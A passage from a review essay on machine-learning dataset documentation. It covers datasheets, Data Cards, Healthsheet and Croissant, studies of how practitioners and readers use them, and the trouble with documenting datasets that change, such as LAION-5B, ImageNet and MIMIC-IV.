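The simplest explanation is that authors write about what a venue asks for. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because the two groups also work with different data. For example, a soil survey raises fewer social concerns than a collection of faces. The difference in maintenance is harder to explain this way, since a soil survey may need correcting too. Even at NeurIPS, almost half the papers gave no maintenance policy, so a user couldn't learn from them whether anyone would fix an error.

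Another way to measure completeness is to score each topic against a written standard. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, based theirs on data curation, a field that grew out of librarianship and archives. Their rubric covers familiar topics, such as how the team collected and annotated the data, as well as some that most forms omit, including the environmental footprint. It also assesses "context awareness", meaning whether the documentation recognises that data is partly subjective and depends on the setting it came from. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to 60 datasets published in the NeurIPS track from 2021 to 2023. According to Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, both this study and the one by Yang and colleagues found that documentation varied enormously in how comprehensive it was. (Their review accidentally credits each study to the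 other's authors.)

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes manually scoring 100 papers submitted to the same track on ten aspects of data quality. It argues that conference checklists and datasheets lack measurable criteria, which may let weak datasets through. A checklist can show that researchers described their quality checks without showing whether those checks were any good.

### When practitioners face the blank form

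Audits of finished documents can't explain why so much is missing. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied the problem from the curator's side, interviewing 14 people on four teams at a large technology company in the summer of 2020. The participants included data scientists, software engineers and a project manager. The researchers then asked each person to answer 51 questions from the datasheet about a dataset they had recently worked with, gave them a good example to follow, and interviewed them again afterward. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and two had helped design the datasheet, so they had no obvious motive to make it look difficult.

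The study produced 11 datasheets. Only one was detailed throughout, and the person who wrote it spent five or six hours, mostly noting where the company already kept each piece of information. The others reported spending between 30 minutes and three hours. Most participants answered the opening yes/no question and ignored the request for a description that followed. One participant, asked why the dataset existed, wrote only that it was for training a particular model. Participants who didn't know an answer often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to confirm anything.

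Heger and colleagues recruited people who worked with static datasets, because the datasheet was designed for those. Ten of the 14 participants nevertheless chose to describe streaming data, although one of the ten was describing several datasets at once. They struggled with questions written for a finished dataset. One wanted to know how to state the collection period when the company had been collecting data since it was founded. Asked for the number of instances, one wrote "> 2 billion" and another explained that the volume varied with traffic.

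Participants had trouble deciding what to describe, as well as with time. Four had built their datasets by combining others, and they couldn't tell whether to describe the combined dataset or its sources. One admitted to switching between the two from one answer to the next. Another asked whether "dataset" meant a file or a kind of data. Such answers can badly mislead a reader. For example, if a team joins its sales records to its customer list and drops every customer whose age is missing, "no missing values" is true of the joined table but false of the customer list. The datasheet may not make clear which one the team meant.

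Many participants used technical terms and names of internal tools without explaining them. They tended to judge a question by whether the answer would be useful to their own team, and one said that the team had never thought of documenting data so that outsiders could understand it without asking. Knowledge was also split among the people who handled the data at different stages, so a complete datasheet would have needed several authors. Those who received the data ready for modelling often didn't know how anyone had collected it, while those close to the collection couldn't answer questions about labels.

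Participants also thought more about whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset than about whether using it was wise. When asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five answered some form of "no". Some objected that they couldn't predict the future. Heger and colleagues found it striking that participants did not connect the questions with preventing harm until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. The datasheet's designers had hoped that answering the questions would make curators reflect, and several participants did find it thought-provoking. But the form evidently needs to include the reasons for its questions about demographic groups or data collectors' pay.

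The participants thought documentation would save them from interruptions and preserve the knowledge of colleagues who left. One team had started keeping its own provenance files after someone developed a model from data of unknown origin. A member of the team said that data was useful, but "useless" without documentation. The obstacle was the effort documentation took. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. Many wanted a form that hid irrelevant questions and filled in whatever software could find. Heger and colleagues support automating simple facts, such as privacy approvals, but warn against automating answers that require thought.

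As they point out, their study did not test datasheets in normal use. They gave every participant the full list of questions in a 15-page Word document, whereas Gebru and colleagues expect organisations to adapt the questions and answer them in stages. Participants also had less reason to track down missing facts than they would for a real release. The short answers are therefore weak evidence of what a well-run programme would produce. The confusion about dataset boundaries is harder to dismiss, because a curator who spent longer on the form would still not know which of two joined datasets it was about.

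### Many new forms, few tests

Researchers have often responded to these difficulties by designing a better form. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues searched research databases, conference proceedings and the wider web in February 2025 and narrowed 1,582 items to 59 publications. Of these, 51 proposed or extended a tool and only eight studied one in practice. More than half of the tools, 31, appeared between 2022 and 2024.

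Few of the designers seem to have worked closely with the people their tools were for. Thirty of the 51 proposals never mention involving users, policymakers or other stakeholders in the design. Ten of the other 21 involved them in some way, but Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues judged that only two built their input into the tool.

That last figure looks low. Gebru and colleagues reorganised the datasheet after product teams tried it, Google's researchers developed Data Cards with 12 teams, and many of the questions added in Healthsheet came from interviews. User feedback also led to the second Nutrition Label. The reviewers must have applied a strict definition or missed some of this work. The 30 proposals that don't mention consulting users are stronger evidence, although some designers may have consulted users and not thought it worth reporting.

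The review also examined how designers expected their tools to help. Some wanted curators to reflect on their choices, some wanted to help consumers scrutinise data quickly, and others hoped to repair disorganised collections. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the original proposals generally offered no evidence that the tools achieved these aims. Later studies by other people sometimes provided such evidence, mainly for the better-known tools. The review covered only publications in English and mostly reflects Western practice, so it may have missed useful work elsewhere.

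Designers also paid little attention to the labour involved. The review cites an estimate of 6 to 24 hours to create a FactSheet template. Further, less visible work includes getting pay records from another department or judging whether material might offend people from an unfamiliar culture. Automation can shift this work rather than remove it, since somebody still has to check whether a language model's description of a dataset is correct.

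In 2022, Fabris and colleagues surveyed the datasets that researchers use to study algorithmic fairness. They wrote full datasheets and Nutrition Labels for three of the best known: Adult, which contains American census records; German Credit, which describes loan applicants; and COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants and scores for their risk of reoffending. Doing the same for the rest would have taken too much work, so the team wrote shorter data briefs for them.

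The short briefs by Fabris and colleagues were a sensible compromise for outsiders who had to reconstruct the facts after a dataset's release. A brief can help researchers find an alternative to Adult, which they may otherwise keep using out of habit. But Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues object that the shorter format left out the questions meant to make curators reflect, and that the survey did not discuss the effect of omitting them. This objection matters more for curators who are still collecting data than for Fabris and colleagues, who wrote their briefs too late to change how the records in German Credit were collected.

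### Whether a datasheet changes what readers do

The effect on readers has been tested least, and the most direct evidence comes from a small experiment. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning engineers and students an invented assignment in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a description of the problem and 171 photographs of faces, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, picked at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 then worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud.

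Ten of the 11 read at least part of the datasheet, although nobody had told them to. Three complained about its length and stopped reading, but came back to it when they had questions about the data.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
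| When asked directly about ethical or legal issues | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result favours datasheets, but the numbers are small. If the datasheet had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. What people were reading makes the effect more believable. Of the seven people in the datasheet group who spoke up unprompted, four did so while reading the datasheet and three while looking at the photographs or the problem description, which both groups had. About as many people in each group spoke up while looking at these shared materials, so the datasheet accounted for the difference.

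One participant's session shows how this can happen. The participant read the datasheet in order, joking that much of it was irrelevant to the task, until reaching the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The curator had answered only "No", and the participant said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." This suggests that even a one-word answer can be useful if the question is good.

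Every engineer without a datasheet could name an ethical issue once the interviewer had asked enough questions, so they didn't lack the knowledge. The datasheet may have helped mainly by showing engineers that ethical issues were part of their job. A manager who asked "Do you see any ethical problems here?" at the start of a project might get much of the same benefit for far less work. Boyd suggests something similar but warns that people could learn to answer a routine question with "no" out of habit.

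The experiment can't show how large the effect would be in the workplace. Participants without a datasheet may have noticed problems but not mentioned them because they thought them irrelevant to a technical exercise. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when bias in policing was on many people's minds. Boyd reports that the datasheet group raised issues earlier, but only in terms of the stages in the table, because she found it too hard to identify exactly when participants recognized an issue.

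Raising an issue also doesn't mean acting on it. Four participants, all of whom had a datasheet, considered finding a different dataset. But nobody built a model, so the study can't show whether datasheets lead to fairer models. Yang and colleagues provide even less direct evidence, in their case about downloads. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card, then deleted the section on how to use the data from cards that had one. The predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. No reader saw the altered cards, and the model may have learned only that popular datasets tend to have such a section.

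The datasheet in Boyd's experiment was also better than most readers can expect. She wrote it herself, answered every part carefully and stated that the photographs were mostly of white people and men. Heger and colleagues note that research on readers has assumed documentation this good. In their own study, five participants found no task to warn against, so an engineer reading those participants' datasheets would have had much less to notice.

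## The assumption that the dataset does not change

Most of the practitioners Heger and colleagues studied used a form meant for finished datasets to describe streaming data. The form's designers had expected this kind of trouble. All five frameworks deal with change in some way, from a line about future work to a full block of questions.

### What the frameworks tell curators to do

In the January 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues warn that their questions may be hard to use with dynamic datasets. If a dataset rarely changes, they recommend a new datasheet with each new version. Streaming data and other data that changes very often will probably need a different workflow and different questions, such as how many instances there are per second.

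The 2021 journal version of *Datasheets for Datasets* keeps the warning and the advice about rare changes but no longer mentions streaming data. Gebru and colleagues don't explain the cut, which they may have made to save space. Readers with streaming data can learn from this version that the form may not fit, but they won't find advice on what to do about it.

The lost advice was only a start. Knowing that a stream produces 200 records per second, or about 17 million a day, helps a consumer buy enough storage, but the consumer also needs to know whether yesterday's records resemble last year's. The documentation would need to give dates for the age distribution, the known errors and the share of missing values, and somebody would have to keep measuring them.

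Holland and colleagues wrote much less about change. They expected people to update their labels, and their summary of the 2018 Label's provenance module includes a "version history". But the same paper also lists version histories and change logs among the modules they were considering for later. The only compulsory module, the metadata, has no field for a version number. The second-generation label added a badge for how often the data is updated. The badge shows consumers that a label might be out of date, but not which parts of it are.

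Arnold and colleagues designed FactSheets to account for change. A supplier that alters its service issues a new FactSheet and keeps the old one, which produces "a series of immutable artifacts", though "immutable" is a little strong because suppliers may still add test results. Arnold and colleagues also imagined posting FactSheets to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. Suppliers also report how often they retrain their models, how much the performance changed each time, and whether the patterns in new data are stable.

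However, companies issue a new FactSheet when the service changes, not when the data behind it changes. The fictitious fingerprint company is collecting customers' prints for the next version of its algorithm, and it does not plan to issue a new FactSheet until that version is ready. This does little harm as long as the current service does not use the new prints, but a change to the old data could do more. Suppose the curators of a public fingerprint database find that some prints have the wrong names attached, and fix them. The company's model was still trained on the errors, but anyone who follows the link in its FactSheet will find the corrected database instead of the one the company used.

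The template for Data Cards has the most detailed fields. Pushkarna and colleagues let the curator classify the data as static, streamed or dynamic and give each source an update frequency, from hourly to yearly. There are also fields for the next planned update and for how long anyone may keep the data. Finally, the curator picks one of four maintenance statuses:

- Regularly updated: the curator releases new versions.
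- Actively maintained: the curator releases no new versions but may still change the data.
- Limited maintenance: the curator fixes technical problems but leaves the data alone.
- Deprecated: the dataset is obsolete, or nobody maintains it.

The status "actively maintained" is awkward because the data can change while the version number stays the same. Google gave this status to a 100,000-image extension of its Open Images dataset, with boxes drawn around the people in the images. The card lists version 1.0 and gives no plans for others, but says that updates will appear on the dataset's website. Two researchers could therefore both truthfully report that they used version 1.0 and have different labels for the same photograph. The "last updated" date on the card would reveal this if Google changed it with every update and both researchers recorded it.

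### Healthsheet's questions about versions

Healthsheet goes furthest in asking curators about versions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues report that every interviewee who worked directly with health datasets mentioned that these datasets change. Floodlight, the collection of smartphone tests for multiple sclerosis, constantly gains new entries, and the team expects more health data to arrive continuously. Other datasets grow without a plan. One participant described curators who release a dataset and later realise that "we have some more data now".

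The questions on versions, slightly shortened, are these:

1. Does the curator release static versions or update the dataset dynamically? How many versions are there, or how frequent are the updates?
2. Does this document describe the original version? If not, which one?
3. Do any versions of the dataset have a datasheet or healthsheet?
4. Does this version come with tasks, labels or a recommended division into training and test data? If so, why these? If not, does any website keep track of the tasks and labels that people have defined?
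5. If the dataset has several versions:
   - Which characteristics have changed between them?
   - Why did the curator create this one?
   - Does it include more patients?
   - Does it include further data on the same patients?
   - Will there be more versions?
   - Is this a sub-version, and if so, does it introduce a new task, new labels or a new division of the data? Why?
   - Do other sub-versions circulate widely, and what do people use them for?

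A sub-version is a variant that researchers make for their own purposes, usually by adding labels. Some sub-versions of MIMIC-III have become popular in their own right. The team had difficulty settling on terms that covered sub-versions, ordinary releases and constantly updated data.

The general datasheet has no equivalent to Question 2. None of its 57 questions covers which version of the dataset the answers describe. The closest one covers whether the dataset has a digital object identifier, a permanent reference code that can point to a single version.

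The questions cover added data better than other kinds of change. Two are about additional data, but none is about patients missing from a later version. When the MIMIC team withheld patients from version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV, it could have recorded this only under the general question on changed characteristics. A curator also can't list a change that nobody has noticed, such as the accidentally altered laboratory codes in version 3.0.

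### How far anyone states the assumption

None of the five frameworks states that datasets do not change. The journal version of *Datasheets for Datasets* comes closest when it notes in its opening that models learn from data "quite often in the form of static datasets", but this describes common practice and allows for exceptions. The article later acknowledges that its questions may cause problems when a dataset is dynamic.

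The assumption comes mostly from the habit of writing one document per version. Such a document describes a snapshot, even if its author expects another version next year. This works as long as the curator gives every change a new version number and a new document, and consumers check that the document they are reading belongs to the copy they have. It fails if the curator changes the data without changing the version number, as Google's "actively maintained" status allows, or releases new data and leaves the old datasheet online.

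The datasheet's workflow makes this worse because curators answer the maintenance questions before they distribute the data. At that stage, the answer to "Is there an erratum?" will almost always be no, and the answer to "Will the dataset be updated?" is a forecast. A curator may answer "no" to the second question in good faith and later find more data.

If a hospital adds a month of admissions, as in the earlier test, the 2018 Label gives readers little warning. Its figures go out of date, and the main clues are the old collection period and size. A datasheet provides the same clues plus the curator's forecast of updates. A completed Data Card or healthsheet should do better because it identifies the version and describes the pattern of updates, but only a revised document would contain the new figures.

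### Six kinds of change

A month of extra admissions is one of the easier changes to notice. Others leave the number of records exactly as it was.

| Change | Example | Most useful question | What the answer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The curator fixes 500 wrong labels | Datasheet: is there an erratum? | Errors found after the curator answered |
| Addition | A hospital adds a year of patients | Healthsheet: does this version have more patients, or more data on the same ones? | How the new patients differ from the old |
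| Deletion | A patient withdraws consent | Datasheet: can people revoke consent, and is there a limit on keeping their data? | Copies that consumers already hold |
| Broken external link | A website takes down a photograph that the dataset only links to | Datasheet: will outside resources continue to exist and stay the same? | Which links have failed since |
| Changed meaning of a field | A hospital adopts a new definition of kidney injury | Healthsheet: which characteristics changed between versions? | Changes within a version, or in the world outside it |
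| Continuous stream | Bedside monitors send readings all day | Data Cards: is the data static, streamed or dynamic? | Whether last month's figures still hold |

The Data Cards template also has a field for what must happen after data is deleted. A curator could use it to require users to erase their copies. The datasheet has no such question, so a patient's data might remain in hundreds of downloaded copies after the patient withdraws from a study.

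A dataset that links to images can change without anyone editing it, because links break. If 5% of the links fail each year (an invented figure), someone who collects the images three years after release will get about 86% of them. The missing images are unlikely to be a random sample, since people may be more likely to take down embarrassing photographs than ordinary ones. The datasheet's question about external resources is useful here because it also covers whether an official archive preserves those resources as they were when the dataset was created.

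A change in meaning is the hardest to catch. In the kidney example, the column keeps its name and every value stays in range, but a "yes" from before the change refers to a different condition than a "yes" from after it. Healthsheet includes a question about which definition the labels follow, but a curator could easily give the current one and forget that it doesn't apply to the older rows.

People who reuse a dataset can also change what its data means. Koesten, Yew and Gregory (2024), in *Human-Data Interaction*, studied Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, clean and merge them, and upload the results. They argue that describing data once, when it is created or published, may not be enough. Software may be able to trace which rows a user added or removed, but a change in what the data means often goes unrecorded. Suppose one table lists each person's income and another lists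 household income. Someone who merges the two "income" columns creates a field that neither datasheet describes, although both datasheets are still correct about the original tables.

Koesten and colleagues conclude that data is better understood as a process than as a fixed object. This view fits Kaggle well, where the most popular datasets usually come with shared code and long discussions, but it fits MIMIC-IV less well because MIMIC-IV has official releases.

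### How a correct figure becomes wrong

Suppose a curator releases 100,000 patient records, of which 2% lack a blood pressure reading, and puts that figure on the datasheet. A year later the curator adds 60,000 records from another clinic, where 10% lack the reading, but doesn't update the sheet. The true share is now a weighted average, in which each batch counts according to its size:

m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

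Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records in the two batches, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares with a missing reading. The old batch lacks 2,000 readings and the new one lacks 6,000. That makes 8,000 out of 160,000, or 5%, while the datasheet still gives 2%. (Simply averaging 2% and 10% would give 6%, which is also wrong.)

A consumer who plans to discard incomplete records will expect to lose 3,200 but will lose 8,000, three quarters of them from the new clinic. If that clinic's patients are poorer than the others, the consumer will have unintentionally discarded 10% of the poorer group's records and 2% of the richer group's. Correcting the datasheet to 5% would not reveal this, since neither batch has that rate, so the curator would need to give both rates.

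The consumer might still notice that something is wrong, because the datasheet gives a total of 100,000 records and the file has 160,000. A question that assumes a finished dataset can therefore also serve as a rough check for changes. This check would fail if the curator had replaced 60,000 old records with 60,000 new ones.

The error in the old figure equals the new batch's share of all the records multiplied by the difference between the rates in the old and new records. Here that is 37.5% of 8 percentage points, or 3 points. If the new records made up only 1% of the total, the figure could not have moved by more than one point, whatever was in them. A curator can therefore reasonably ignore small additions for percentages like this one.

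### LAION-5B: a tiny change that mattered

Small changes can be very serious in other ways. LAION-5B is a dataset for training image generators. According to LAION, the non-profit that released it, the dataset has more than 5.85 billion entries and contains links to material on the public web but no images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the dataset offline.

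On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) announced a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. It had worked with the Stanford group and with child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, which track child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. LAION describes the new dataset as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM". The word "known" is important because checking against lists can't find material that nobody has listed.

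About one in every 2.6 million links was removed. That change is too small to show up in any percentage on a datasheet, yet it determined whether anyone should have been using the dataset at all. A datasheet saved with a copy downloaded in early 2023 would not mention it. Even a change log, the usual remedy, has limits here, because a complete one would be a directory of links to abuse images.

The withdrawal also did not change models already trained on the data. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the Stanford group had recommended retiring image generators trained on LAION-5B and ending their distribution "where feasible". Runway had only recently removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face when the article was published in September 2024, about nine months after the Stanford report. Under the rule that Arnold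 and colleagues proposed, a service running that model would not have needed a new FactSheet, because the model itself had not changed.

### ImageNet: one name, several datasets

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, dates from 2009 and became a standard test of object recognition. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Thousands of these categories were for people, and some were insults. The ImageNet team had left out terms marked as offensive in WordNet, but many other offensive terms remained.

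In January 2019, ImageNet's team disabled downloads of the full dataset while it studied these categories, but left the 1,000 categories from its competition available. That September, The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that the team had found 438 "unsafe" categories, which were offensive in any context, and 1,155 "sensitive" ones, which were offensive in some. The team was removing the images in all 1,593 categories. A later ImageNet notice gives the number of filtered categories as 2,702. The difference is probably due to categories that a photograph cannot show, which the team had also set out to identify.

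*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes the research behind the removal. The researchers were responding to reports that vision models made offensive predictions and worked less well for underrepresented groups. One cause they examine is WordNet's "stagnant concept vocabulary". This is an unusual change of meaning, because the words stayed the same while ideas about acceptable labels changed. A question about differences between versions wouldn't reveal it, since an offensive label could pass unchanged from one release to the next.

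The competition images changed later. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* describes a version in which the team blurred the faces of 562,000 people in more than a quarter of a million images. The team planned to replace the original with this version. "We trained on ImageNet" could therefore refer to the full dataset before or after the removals, or to the competition images with or without blurred faces. Readers need to know which version was used, but none of the datasheet's questions would reliably get that information.

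### The case for fixed snapshots

Researchers still have good reasons to want data that stays the same. If a laboratory reports that its model is 90% accurate, another laboratory can check the figure only by testing on the same records. An investigator who wants to know why a service made a harmful decision two years ago similarly needs the data as it was then. Arnold and colleagues wanted the right people to be able to identify exactly which version of a service was running at any past moment and which data had trained it, and to reproduce its old outputs. None of this is possible if the supplier has overwritten the training data.

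Fixed data also makes scores comparable. Researchers trained 24 types of image recognition model on both the original ImageNet and the version with blurred faces. *De-Facing ImageNet* reports that the models trained on blurred images were less accurate by under 1% on average, but by 8.71% for masks and 8.93% for harmonicas, which people usually hold near their faces. Even the average loss, which ImageNet's team called marginal and which is marginal for many purposes, can obscure which of two models is better. If one laboratory's model scores 80.0% with the original images and another's scores 79.6% with the blurred ones, the second might well be better, but nobody can tell without running both on the same version.

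That is a reason to keep each version fixed and identifiable, but it doesn't rule out releasing new ones. MIMIC-IV largely does both, since researchers can name the version they used while the hospital's data continues to grow. The datasheet can also change after release. If someone finds an error in a snapshot, the curator can record it there without changing the data.

Curators sometimes have to choose between keeping an old version of a dataset available and protecting the people in it. The datasheet includes a question on whether older versions will remain available, and for reproducibility the best answer is yes. LAION could not responsibly give that answer for the original LAION-5B, and a hospital may be unable to give it when a patient withdraws consent. The ImageNet team's plan to discard the unblurred photographs would likewise protect the people in them but make older results harder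 to check. In such cases the curator can at least keep a description of the old version and the reason for its removal, so that later readers know why they can't repeat an experiment.

With streaming data, a team can save the readings from a fixed period, such as March to May, and document them as an ordinary dataset. Other people can then repeat the team's tests exactly. But if the readings come from a hospital that buys new monitors in June, a reproducible score on the spring data could still be a poor guide to how the model performs on patients in December.

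## Documentation that is updated along with the data

If a hospital replaces its monitors, its documentation of the old ones no longer describes new readings. Somebody has to notice, find the right document and update it. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by letting anyone edit the documentation, putting it in fields that software can check, recording the history of changes within the database, and using programs to write the documents.

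### Cards that anyone can edit

In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed the dataset cards for Hugging Face. A published paper can't change when its dataset does, so they wanted the cards to be "living documents". They put the cards on GitHub, where anyone could add to or correct them. GitHub also keeps earlier versions, so a reader can look up what a card contained on a given date.

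The person who adds a dataset to the library may not have made it and may be unable to fill in many sections of its documentation. The team therefore filled each empty section with "More Information Needed" to encourage others to complete it later. This wording is less ambiguous than the "N/A" on some of Google's Data Cards.

Open editing works best for things that people learn after the release. Suppose a dataset contains pairs of sentences, and a model has to predict whether the second follows from the first. A year later, a researcher finds that the answer is nearly always "no" when the second sentence contains "not", so a model can score well without using the first. The curators didn't know this when they wrote the dataset card, but the researcher can add it under limitations.

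Nobody gets a warning when a card becomes wrong, and McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that people may make harmful decisions based on outdated documentation. An invitation to edit is also easy to ignore, as the thousands of empty cards on Hugging Face show. Organisers of shared projects have more influence. The same team, which designed cards for GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text, argues that such projects can make documentation a condition of taking part. This requirement should produce a card when someone submits a dataset, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will revise the card later.

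### Fields that software can check

A program can check whether a list of files and columns still matches the data more easily than it can check a paragraph of prose. Croissant, the format that NeurIPS asks for, provides such a list. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standards for machine learning, maintains Croissant and describes the current version, 1.1, in its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata.

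This is part of a record for an invented collection of heart-rate readings:

```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "ward-heart-rates",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "isLiveDataset": true,
  "distribution": [
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "readings_2025.csv",
      "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
      "sha256": "9f2c41..." },
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "readings_2026.csv",
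      "encodingFormat": "text/csv" }
  ],
  "rai:dataLimitations": "One hospital; no children.",
  "rai:dataReleaseMaintenancePlan": "New rows every day."
}
```

A complete record would also include the licence, the creator, the web address and a description of each column. The long code after "sha256" is a checksum, which a program calculates from the contents of a file. If anyone changes a single reading in the 2025 file, the file will no longer match its checksum. The 2026 file has no checksum because the hospital is still adding to it.

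The line "isLiveDataset" indicates that the dataset keeps changing. For such datasets, MLCommons recommends keeping the same version number when new rows are added and changing it when the curator corrects data from an earlier year. Two people who download version 2.1.0 in March and October will therefore have different data. To repeat an experiment, they should select the records by date.

Selecting by date works if the hospital only adds rows. If it corrects a March reading in June, a consumer who selects the March readings will get different values before and after the correction, with no checksum to reveal the change. The curator can avoid this by putting each day's readings in a new file and never editing that file afterward. Every file can then have a checksum from the start, as in the specification's example of daily stock prices.

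The format also gives the data and the metadata separate version numbers, so a curator who rewrites the limitations but not the readings can show that only the description has changed.

Software can quickly produce much of such a record. *Croissant Baker* presents a tool that reads a folder of files and writes the record without uploading anything, which matters to hospitals that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. The tool took about 13 seconds to process a full copy of MIMIC-IV, so a curator could run it for every release. In tests on outside datasets, its output agreed with reference records for 97% to 100% of the items compared. Most of these comparisons checked the type of data in each column, such as whole numbers or dates, not what the column means.

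Validation also misses changes in meaning. When the tool's developers removed a file, renamed another or changed a column's name, the checking software detected the change, but it would not detect a new definition of kidney injury, for example.

The lines in the sample that begin with "rai" cover responsible AI. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 such fields, drawing on earlier forms such as Data Cards and the Nutrition Label. All but one contain free text. The maintenance field, for example, covers how often the data changes, who looks after it and when they will retire it. A program can check that the field isn't empty, but not whether the hospital follows its plan. The exception is the field for collection dates, which software could use to flag old data. This would help with satellite images used to monitor disasters or predict harvests, which MLCommons notes can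 become obsolete once the relevant period has passed.

Version 1.1 added a standard way to record provenance. A curator can link a dataset, a file or even a single label to its source, the process that produced it and the person or program responsible. If the curators of a source dataset fix an error, software could follow these links to find other datasets that may need the same fix. This works only if the links identify the right version. The specification's own example gives a dataset's source as "ImageNet", a name that has covered several different sets of images.

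NeurIPS now requires some of these fields. According to the NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines, sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face generate the basic record automatically, but authors must add the required responsible AI fields themselves. These include limitations, biases, sensitive information, social impact, source datasets and how the data was collected and processed. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without these fields. Under the guidelines, leaving them out may also be grounds for rejection.

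However, the required list includes neither the maintenance plan nor the line that marks a dataset as live. The conference checks the record when the authors submit it, so a dataset could pass and then change the following month without breaking any of these rules.

### Citing data that keeps changing

A researcher who uses a changing database needs a way to identify the data behind a result. Rauber, Asmi and colleagues (2015), in *Approaches to Making Data Citeable*, point out that the usual forms of citation work only for data that is never added to or corrected. Describing the selection in words, such as "patients over 65 admitted in spring", is rarely precise enough. DCMI's *Approaches to Making Dynamic Data Citable* (2015) explains that saving a copy for every study takes up too much space when the data is large.

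The group's solution was to cite the query, the instruction that selects records from a database. Rauber, Asmi and colleagues (2015), in *Data Citation of Evolving Data*, published it as a set of recommendations from the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation for sharing research data. In outline, it works like this:

1. The database never overwrites a value. When the hospital corrects a reading, the database keeps the old row, records when it stopped being valid and adds a new row.
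2. A researcher runs a query, and the system saves the query with the time.
3. The system calculates a checksum from the results.
4. It gives the saved query a persistent identifier, such as a digital object identifier, which the researcher can print in a paper.
5. When a reader follows the identifier, the system runs the query on the data as it stood at the saved time and compares the checksums.

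The system must also return the rows in the same order each time, since a different order would change the checksum. An invented table shows how old results survive a correction:

| Patient | Heart rate | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 1 March | |
| B | 900 | 1 March | 10 April |
| B | 90 | 10 April | |
| C | 75 | 2 May | |

A researcher who queries a database for every patient's heart rate on 5 April gets 88 and 900, with an average of 494. The same query on 5 May returns 88, 90 and 75, with an average of about 84. If the researcher's paper cites only the name of the database, a reader can't tell where 494 came from. With the saved query, the reader can retrieve the original rows and see that 90 was mistyped as 900. The reader can also run the query on today's data to check whether the paper's conclusion still holds after the correction.

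The method turns part of a changing database back into a snapshot. A datasheet written for that snapshot stays correct because the selected rows no longer change. But somebody still has to explain the data, because a query can retrieve every reading from June without showing that the hospital changed its monitors that month.

The checksum also doesn't show why records were deleted. If a patient withdraws and the hospital erases their rows completely, the old query will return fewer records and the checksum won't match.

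The hospital's database must also keep earlier versions of its data. *Theory and Practice of Data Citation* (2017) found workable methods for ordinary tables, although some needed to be more efficient. It called for a major advance for RDF, a format that stores facts as a network of links. *Reproducible Hybrid Time-Travel Retrieval in Evolving Corpora* (2024) cites a 2021 review of systems that had put the Research Data Alliance's recommendations into practice, which ranged from collections of files to large databases. The paper applies the recommendations to search engines, so that a researcher can reproduce an old list of search results after the collection has grown. The Research Data Alliance (2025) has since updated its recommendations, which still centre on the query.

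### Documents written by software

Software that processes the data can also document the changes it makes. In *Data Readiness Report*, Afzal, Rajmohan C and colleagues (2020) propose a report that describes a dataset before and after cleaning, scores its quality and logs who changed what and when. They expect software to produce nearly all of it, apart from basic details such as the intended use. The log is especially useful for a dataset that several people edit, because it records each correction automatically.

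One of their sample reports, on whether breast cancer returned in 286 patients, also shows what can go wrong. The software judged 23 of the labels suspicious and gave the labels a quality score of 0.92, the share it had not flagged. According to the log, a user then modified those 23 records, and the score rose to 0.98. The higher score is evidence that the labels now fit the patterns the software expected, but not that they are right. Only the medical records could establish that, because a correct label for a patient whose cancer returned unexpectedly could also look like an error.

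The other sample covers Adult, the census dataset, and lists no missing values among 488,415 entries. But the public file contains thousands of unknown values, such as people's occupations, which it marks with a question mark. The software probably counted only blank cells, so it would repeat the mistake every time it updated the report.

Afzal and colleagues present these reports as illustrations and don't measure their accuracy. There are now two large tests of documents written by language models.

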